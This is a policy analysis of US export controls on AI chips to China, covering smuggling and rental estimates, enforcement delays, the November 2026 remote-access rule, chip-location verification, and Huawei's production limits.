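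A single detection rate for every case is also unrealistic, since billion-dollar schemes are probably easier to notice than a few boxes of cards. Suppose investigators caught half of the volume in schemes the size of Supermicro's and Megaspeed's, but only a tenth of the rest. The diversion estimate would then be about 500,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's median, but about half of it would come from smaller cases, for which there is very little evidence.

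The detected share of the smuggling in 2024 and 2025 will also rise as more cases surface. Rerunning the same model in 2027 with an unchanged detection rate would therefore give a higher estimate, even if no one had smuggled another chip.

### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI's second estimate starts from the buyers' side. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so sellers advertise and talk to reporters. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips and spoke to 11. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

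Epoch AI estimates smuggling by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which gives a total of roughly 146,000. A few very large sellers push the average above this middle value.

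For 2025, the method uses a wider range for the number of sellers, from 20 to 200, and allows for much larger volumes between April and July, when the H20 needed an American licence. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted AI chips reached China in those months, with one seller, Gate of the Era, handling almost $400 million. Over both years, the method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

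The same chips can pass through several dealers before they reach a user, and two sellers may advertise the same stock, so counting sellers could overstate the total. Sellers may also exaggerate their volumes to attract buyers. But some companies arrange their own imports through shell firms and never appear in the market. Epoch AI's 82% allows for this, but it is a judgement based on the known cases, all of which involved middlemen.

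Epoch AI then averages the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the reseller figure because both distributions have long tails of very high values, and averaging them pulls the median up.

### How the three estimates relate

Epoch AI's estimate is the highest of the three main ones. The earliest, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers only 2024 and appears in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e covers the period to the end of 2025. The table gives the medians as Epoch AI lists them.

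| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e smuggled through 2025 | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

CNAS rounds its figure to 140,000 chips and thinks the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers or chipmakers, and send some of them on to China. The Megaspeed allegations closely fit the second route.

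CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stocks that sellers mentioned implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024.

In H100e, Epoch AI's total for both years is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference comes from a higher chip count and half from a more powerful mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that H100s and H200s made up 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, where A100s had a larger share. It also assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which the Financial Times's reporting and the Supermicro indictment support.

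The three estimates are close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward. Epoch AI took its number of sellers for 2024 and much of its range for their sales from CNAS, and several of the same sellers appear in its database of diversions. All three rely on a handful of newspaper investigations from 2024. If the reporters met unusually large sellers, or sellers who exaggerated their sales, all three estimates would be too high.

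The diversion half of Epoch AI's estimate is the newest evidence because it relies mainly on a federal indictment and Bloomberg's inventory count. But its central result also depends on the detection rate, which the reseller estimate cannot independently confirm.

The SemiAnalysis investigation *No Red Flags* estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s. That is in the upper half of Epoch AI's interval, though the SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

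### What the smuggled chips were worth in time

ChinaTalk estimates that the compute inside China at the end of 2025 was 1.8 million H100e, a quarter of it smuggled. Replacing its smuggling figure with Epoch AI's raises the total to about 2.0 million and the smuggled share to a third. Without smuggling the total would have been about 1.4 million, so by Epoch AI's figure smuggling made it about 1.5 times as large.

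If the compute needed for a frontier run grows 3.3-fold to fivefold a year, the stock-and-flow model implies that a stock 1.5 times as large can support frontier runs for three to four months longer if it then stops growing, or five to ten months longer if it keeps doubling every year. At the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, China's stock would be 1.8 times as large as at the lower end, which adds four to six months if the stock stops growing. The disagreement about how many chips smugglers moved before 2026 therefore changes the estimated delay by some months.

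This treats all the chips as one pool. Smuggling may matter more to a company that cannot buy what it needs legally. The most powerful smuggled chips are also better suited to large training runs than the H20s and domestic chips that make up much of the legal supply.

### From shipment to charge

Arrests and charges came long after the chips had gone to work.

| Case | When the chips moved | First public charges | Position in December 2026 |
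|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 2024–2025, including $510 million in April and May 2025 (alleged) | March 2026 | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | Hsu and his company have pleaded guilty |
| Megaspeed | From 2023 onwards (alleged) | December 2026, against Shao only | The company is not charged |

The first charges came ten months after the best-documented Supermicro shipments. During that time the compute needed for a frontier training run grew roughly three- to fourfold, so the servers had already done some of their most valuable work. The longest delay was for Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, about two years before the first charges connected with the company. The delay may be partly due to the Commerce Department pausing its inquiry at the Justice Department's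 request, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). These delays are still shorter than the one in the Toshiba Machine case of the 1980s.

Officials can act before they charge anyone. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the South-East Asian buyer long before the indictment, according to Epoch AI, and the inspection of Megaspeed took place 18 months before the first charges. Such steps can cut off future supply, but they don't bring back chips that have already left.

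By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling. Whether this deters others depends on the profit. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, so a smuggler who buys $100 million worth could make $50 million to $100 million before costs. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be $200 million here. With a 25% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $50 million, about equal to the profit at the lower resale price and half the profit at the higher one. A smuggler outside the reach of American courts may never pay the fine, and prison is a stronger threat only to people whom the police can arrest.

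BIS has few resources to enforce export controls. Its budget was $191 million in 2025, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases had probably made $140 million in profit. The White House asked Congress to give BIS $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027.

The rules also changed slowly. In August 2024, newspapers described South-East Asian shell companies buying chips for China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for most of the region from May 2025, but the administration dropped it. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. This was about 27 months after the first detailed reports, a lag more than twice as long as for the A800 and H800.

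### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would make chips report their own location. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have required location checks on controlled chips within six months of becoming law. It would also have required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. The bill is one of the companions to the AI OVERWATCH Act and had not become law by 5 December 2026. CNAS argues that BIS could make such checks a condition of export licences now, without waiting for Congress.

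The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in China, whose nearest province is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

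Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method highly in a comparison of ten that governments could introduce within about a year. Its main weakness is that a chip in a shipping container or a warehouse can't answer. They also rate two other methods as highly effective:

- Inspectors could visit data centres and compare serial numbers with official records. This takes a lot of staff, and BIS does not generally require buyers to keep inventories that inspectors could check against.
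- Officials could ask an owner to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice. An owner who had sold those chips on could not produce them.

Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, and paperwork can be forged. Background checks on buyers would help most before a sale. They could have flagged Megaspeed in 2023, when the firm had almost no money and changed owners four days before Nvidia certified it.

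The Supermicro replicas show how an inspection can fail. One defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors were on site. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone present and test whether the machines work. A replica could not have responded to a location check because it had no working chip. The buyer would then have had to explain why thousands of servers were not responding, but only if someone at BIS asked. Avellar and Grunewald want accredited private auditors to do much of this work because they doubt that even $450 million would give BIS enough staff, but no accreditation system exists yet.

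Nvidia has opposed some of these ideas, arguing publicly in August 2025 that hackers could exploit kill switches or backdoors built into its chips. A location check requires neither, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, which customers could choose to install. Huang told senators that the company had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, created a chief compliance officer and formed a board committee on export controls. He also argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. If installation remains voluntary, customers involved in smuggling are the least likely to install the software.

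A location check required only on exported chips would miss those that smugglers buy inside the United States, as some did in the Gatekeeper network. Manufacturers would have to build the check into every chip to cover these purchases. Even then, it would not reach chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install an update that reveals where the chips are.

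## Renting restricted chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent a restricted chip in Malaysia or Singapore and use it over a network without breaking American law, so it did not need to smuggle the chip into China.

Export rules apply to goods, software and technology that leave one country for another. A developer in Shanghai who rents servers in Malaysia can send them data and a program and get back a trained model while the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

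Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that Chinese companies could rent chips from data centres in third countries or in the United States. BIS could have restricted rentals in third countries by attaching conditions to the chips it let American firms export, but it had not done so. It had less power over rentals in the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export. Tan thinks Chinese companies mostly chose third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

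### What Chinese companies rented

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* also notes that offshore training had grown steadily since that April, when Washington restricted the H20. The restriction probably moved some of the demand abroad.

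Tan gives chip counts for two deals. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so the two deals come to roughly 5,000 and 34,000 H100e.

Shenzhen University spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on access to A100s and H100s in Amazon's cloud, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. At around three dollars an hour, that pays for only one H100 for about a year. The university bought the access through an intermediary, so Amazon may not have known who its customer was.

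Company accounts suggest that some data-centre operators depend heavily on Chinese customers. DayOne, a data-centre company in Singapore, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters presumed to be ByteDance, according to Hwang (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

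### Estimating the total

Nobody publishes a count of rented chips. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents.

The upper figure starts from the about 20 million H100e that chipmakers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million, and then the capacity that American frontier labs use, which left 11 million. A further adjustment for other buyers brought the figure to 9 million. This is all the capacity that was for rent worldwide, so it is a ceiling and a poor measure of Chinese demand. The lower figure is the sum of what journalists have reported Chinese companies renting. King thinks the true amount is closer to the lower figure, if the reports are accurate.

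ChinaTalk's study of demand is a check on its estimate of about a million H100e. Developers in China seem to use 2.8 million H100e, and subtracting the chips inside the country also leaves about a million. But both numbers in this subtraction are uncertain, and using Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling reduces the result to 800,000.

Renting was also growing. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that renting could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to the AP story *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

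### Four years to close the gap

Analysts saw the problem within months of the first controls. *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), a conversation with the researchers Lennart Heim and Chris Miller published on 23 February 2023, raised the question of controls on cloud computing. That October, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the government require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

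The Biden administration proposed requiring cloud providers to check their customers in January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Reuters that the government also had to think about restricted chips in American cloud data centres, according to Nover's *Enter the cloud wars*. The first Trump administration had proposed customer checks too, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, but neither proposal led to a working system.

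In 2024 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let BIS treat remote access as an export, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in 2026, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described it as a bill at the end of July. The AI Diffusion Rule's limited restrictions on cloud access lapsed with the rest of the rule in May 2025.

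Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that by 31 August 2026 the government was considering limits on remote access. BIS released its rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The response lag was 1,504 days from 7 October 2022, when the chip controls created the gap, to the date the rule took effect. That is nearly four times the lag for the A800 and H800.

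Part of the delay was deliberate. Tan suggests that officials may have seen advantages in leaving cloud access unrestricted, because it brought American companies revenue, let intelligence agencies observe Chinese work, and kept a restriction in reserve for a crisis. Nvidia had also opposed wider controls on overseas data centres, according to Hwang. The rule came out four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over the Megaspeed affair. BIS had been working on the rule for months, but the scandal probably affected its timing.

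### The May 2026 guidance on buyers abroad

Chinese companies also used chips abroad by buying them through foreign subsidiaries. BIS had required a licence for such sales since 17 November 2023, but a drafting error put the requirement in doubt.

The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies to a different section of the regulations. When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS answered a little over a year later, on 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it operates.

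According to Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, one anonymous source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through this gap. Nvidia said the Commerce Department had already imposed the requirement on it directly by letter, so any large flow of its chips would have had to come mainly through server makers and resellers. The guidance also let data centres keep using the chips they already had, so chips that went through the gap stayed in service.

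### The rule of November 2026

The new rule still controls the shipment of chips, but permission to ship them now depends on who will use them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS reviews applications case by case.

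"Significant" means a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

or about 330 B200s. INF Tech's Indonesian chips were about seven times over this limit and Tencent's Japanese ones about 45 times. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so a developer that stayed just under the limit could still repeat that run in about five months instead of two. For comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each middle-tier country import chips worth 790,000,000 TPP over three years, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). That cap counted chips by the country they sat in and took far less notice of who used them.

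Morrison Foerster describes two provisions that make the limit harder to avoid. Operators must add together data centres that are networked to work as one, and a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

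Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat, but they can run on the same chips that train language models. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its tenant is computing, and it was similarly difficult to know what Soviet institutes were computing on Western computers.

The rule's second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the user is. Hwang reported two days before the release that the plan also covered Norway and South Africa, so officials seem to have dropped both at a late stage. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly.

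Chinese companies may still be able to get around the controls by renting chips in American data centres. Bureau of Industry and Security documents describe the new control as applying to overseas data centres, and a domestic sale is still not an export. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both foreign and American data centres.

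### Objections from Singapore and the industry

Singapore's government avoided openly criticising the rule. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the country's ministries said they were studying the rule and discussing "trusted access for Singapore companies" with Washington. The phrase points to the main grievance, which is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep bringing chips into Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. All of these companies must also check whether any customer has a parent company in China.

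Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to be a transit point for chips. Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. Malaysia has the most to lose, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, quotes a former manager of a Malaysian project who thinks that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia may never be built. The former manager also said that operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might have gone unused anyway.

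Another objection is that the rule will push the region towards Chinese hardware. Tan takes this seriously as a long-run risk but notes that Chinese suppliers have few chips to spare for export. Until that changes, a Malaysian operator that gives up Nvidia chips cannot get comparable ones in quantity elsewhere.

The strongest evidence that the rule hurts its targets came from Tencent. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models, according to the AP story. His admission carries some weight because executives usually have reason to reassure investors. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Beijing called the rule "economic coercion".

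### Doubts about enforcement

A renter can hide more easily than a smuggler because it needs no warehouse or freight forwarder. It can also sign up through a shell company, mask its location and split a job among several providers. Rented clusters in separate, unconnected data centres, each below 760 H100 equivalents, would not obviously exceed the threshold, though training across them would be considerably slower.

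Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud providers already measure how much computing each customer uses, because they bill for it. This gives them an advantage over customs officers, since a provider can spot a large customer even if it cannot tell who is behind the account. The rule leaves most customer checks to the providers, who lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away.

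The government's side is weaker. Tan cites GAO findings that checking hardware exports already stretches BIS. BIS must now also enforce a rule that it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) adds that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing those five.

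The sanction for existing data centres, losing access to future chips, also matters much less to an operator whose halls are full and whose Chinese tenant has signed for seven years. It is a serious threat to operators that are still expanding, as most in Johor are. Washington can put a company with full halls on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed and six related firms on 24 November. The Malaysian government then told data centres not to host or serve those firms. Such local help may matter more than the licence requirement.

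### Rented and smuggled chips compared

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting about a million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, more than the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in. Losing all the rented chips would cut the compute available to Chinese developers from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e. In the stock-and-flow model, where frontier compute needs grow by a factor g of 3.3 to 5 a year, that loss would set developers back by ln(2.8 ÷ 1.8) ÷ ln g years, or three to four and a half months, about as much time as smuggling gained them.

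Stopping smugglers doesn't disable the chips they have already delivered, which keep working for several more years. A renter, by contrast, loses access to the compute on the day the provider closes the account. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* adds that a provider can cut off one user while continuing to serve others. The chips then go to another customer, possibly an American one.

Stockpiling rented capacity works badly for the same reason. Reuters reported that Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were trying to book Nvidia capacity abroad in the days before the rule, much as they had rushed to buy A800s and H20s. A chip bought before a deadline can still be used afterwards, but a contract signed in early November 2026 for more than 760 H100e is good only until 17 February 2027, unless the data centre operator gets a licence or ignores the rule.

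A company that trains a model on rented chips in Johor can copy the model's weights to China and run them on domestic chips. It keeps the weights even if its rental account is later closed.

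## Production estimates for Chinese chips

China's own chip production matters more as the routes to foreign chips close. Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, so analysts estimate the number from production inputs.

### From wafers to chips

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Some dies have defects and go to waste. A packaging plant mounts the good ones beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and loses a few more in the process. This gives two upper limits on output:

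chips allowed by logic = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

chips allowed by memory = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. A company can make no more chips than the lower of the two limits.

Yield falls exponentially as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. Huawei's 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its successor, the 950, has two of about 400. At the defect density in the example, a wafer would produce about 14 good dies of the larger size or 50 of the smaller, so the smaller size gives more than twice as much working silicon. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei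 shrank the dies.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which matches a figure the Wall Street Journal reported for Huawei's plans. Epoch AI based its estimate on the memory available for each type of chip.

Dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by an H100's gives its value in H100e. The 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for an H100, so it counts as 0.51 H100e. The 910C has no direct support for 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) lists the 910C's 16-bit speed as 800 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100, so it counts as 0.81 H100e.

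| Chip | Units | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 348,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 888,000 |

The total is within 1% of Epoch AI's own 880,000. About 44% of it depends on foreign memory.

The 910C row shows how the memory calculation works. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million memory stacks that Chinese firms had stockpiled, or about 166 million gigabytes. Chips made in late 2024 and 2025 used roughly 122 million gigabytes, allowing for packaging losses. The remainder is enough for 280,000 chips, and using smuggled memory in 2025 left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000. The smuggling figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred it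 from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory. Epoch AI calls it highly speculative.

The logic limit is much higher. The 1.07 million 950s need about 2.7 million good dies if a fifth of the chips fail in packaging. At 50 good dies per wafer, that is about 4,500 wafers a month. Adding every die for the 910Cs, at the 30% yield the bank Mizuho estimated for that chip in 2025, brings the total to about 8,200. SMIC, which makes most of China's advanced chips, should have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Huawei would need about a seventh of that.

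### Why the estimates differ

Forecasts for 2026 differ widely, mostly according to whether the forecaster started from wafers or from memory.

| Basis of the estimate | Published figure | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 chips | 121,000 |
| Bloomberg, Huawei's target for the 910C | 600,000 chips | 485,000 |
| Bloomberg, Huawei's target for all Ascend chips | Up to 1.6 million dies | 650,000 |
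| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, SMIC's wafers only | Over 5 million dies in the fourth quarter | 2 million in one quarter |

IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports the Bloomberg figures, which date from 2025. The SemiAnalysis figure comes from 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. It assumes that SMIC gives Huawei half its advanced capacity and that fewer than half the dies work. On those assumptions, I would expect 60,000 wafers a month to yield at most 3.6 million dies a quarter, so the forecast must also assume more wafers or smaller dies. JP Morgan expected 600,000 to 650,000 large dies, a small fraction of the SemiAnalysis forecast.

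SemiAnalysis did not expect Huawei to turn all those dies into chips, because it predicted that HBM would replace SMIC as the bottleneck by the end of 2025. The disagreement about finished chips is therefore mainly about how much foreign HBM Huawei still has, how much it can smuggle, and whether a chip without HBM should count in full.

Estimates can also be confusing because some count dies and others count chips. A 910C contains two dies, so a count of dies can look like twice as many chips. Revenue provides a separate check. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* implies an average price of $8,000 if Huawei sells 1.5 million chips, whereas Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. Either the cheaper models sell for far less, or Huawei will sell fewer than 1.5 million chips this year and keep some for its own data centres.

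Even production in 2025 is uncertain. Mizuho forecast 700,000 chips and Epoch AI estimates 800,000, while Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress to expect no more than 200,000. Errors of this size would not change Epoch AI's conclusion about 2026, since even at the extremes of its confidence intervals Huawei makes only 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

### Lithography

Chipmakers print the finest features on modern chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes and China cannot buy. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. SMIC exposes the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns to print finer lines than this light can in one pass. Each extra pass takes machine time and risks misalignment, which lowers the yield.

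SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch AI expects this gap to last until 2030, because it doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. A new restriction on SMIC's supplies might therefore not affect deliveries for most of a year.

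Other SMIC customers also need the wafers Huawei uses, including makers of phone processors and Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei described in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that Huawei is building its own factories, which could match SMIC's capacity.

### Memory

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could then make about a million H100e a year using only Chinese HBM, little more than it makes in 2026 using HBM from all sources. Under a much more optimistic assumption about Chinese memory plants, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, still well below what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

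The United States restricted HBM in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, which implies a stock lag of one to two years. Few such lags have been measured. Signs of scarcity appeared before the stockpile's expected end. The 950PR, in mass production by the first quarter of 2026, has only half the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei intended it for processing a user's request, which needs less bandwidth than generating the answer, and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

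Huawei's 2028 output of chips made with Chinese HBM would equal one million H100s by arithmetic speed, but 2.8 million by memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving users.

### Software

The largest AI developers have used Nvidia's software, CUDA, for years and reported its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Zhipu's GLM-5, which relied entirely on domestic chips, shows that the difficulty can be overcome.

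H100e figures do not account for differences in software. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced almost five times as much text with one piece of serving software as with another. Similarly large software problems could make a Chinese chip far less useful in practice than its specification suggests, although they are easier to fix than a lack of lithography machines.

Huawei also compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips at full speed, and the company plans one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In the larger system, data passing between distant chips will have to share connections, which will slow communication, though less than the slow links between distant processors did in clusters of the 1990s.

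### The dies from TSMC

Much of Huawei's recent chip output was partly foreign-made. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but according to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of advanced TSMC wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Analysts put the total at roughly three million dies. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

The two figures are consistent. At an assumed price of $10,000 a wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. Three million good dies would then require 60 from each wafer, which has room for about 80.

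Each die has half the speed of a 910C, or about 0.4 H100e, so three million dies equal 1.2 million H100e, or close to a million after packaging losses. That is more than the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China as finished chips by the end of 2025, and the dies cost Huawei a small fraction as much. The dies still needed memory, so this leak added that much computing power only because Chinese firms had also stockpiled HBM.

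TSMC's dies also distort the estimates of domestic production. ChinaTalk counts 904,000 H100 equivalents of Chinese-made chips through 2025, about half the compute in China, but TSMC's dies could account for most of the 904,000. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that Huawei would use up its TSMC dies within nine months, so 2026 is the first year in which Huawei's output depends mainly on Chinese factories.

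### The foundry rule

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, cannot easily tell what it is making. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts may bar a foundry from studying the customer's design file, and the file may not reveal the chip's performance. The October 2023 rules had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. A customer could keep each die below that number and have a packaging company join several dies into one powerful chip.

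The rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. It presumes that any advanced logic chip, roughly those of the 16-nanometre generation or newer, is a restricted AI chip, unless one of three conditions applies:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as authorised because it is based in Taiwan or certain allied countries and agrees to report on its business.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
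- A packaging company on an approved list confirms the same.

The rule took effect 832 days after the first chip controls, under which foundries relied largely on what their customers told them. Most of that lag was the time it took to discover the problem, since BIS acted within months after the Huawei dies came to light.

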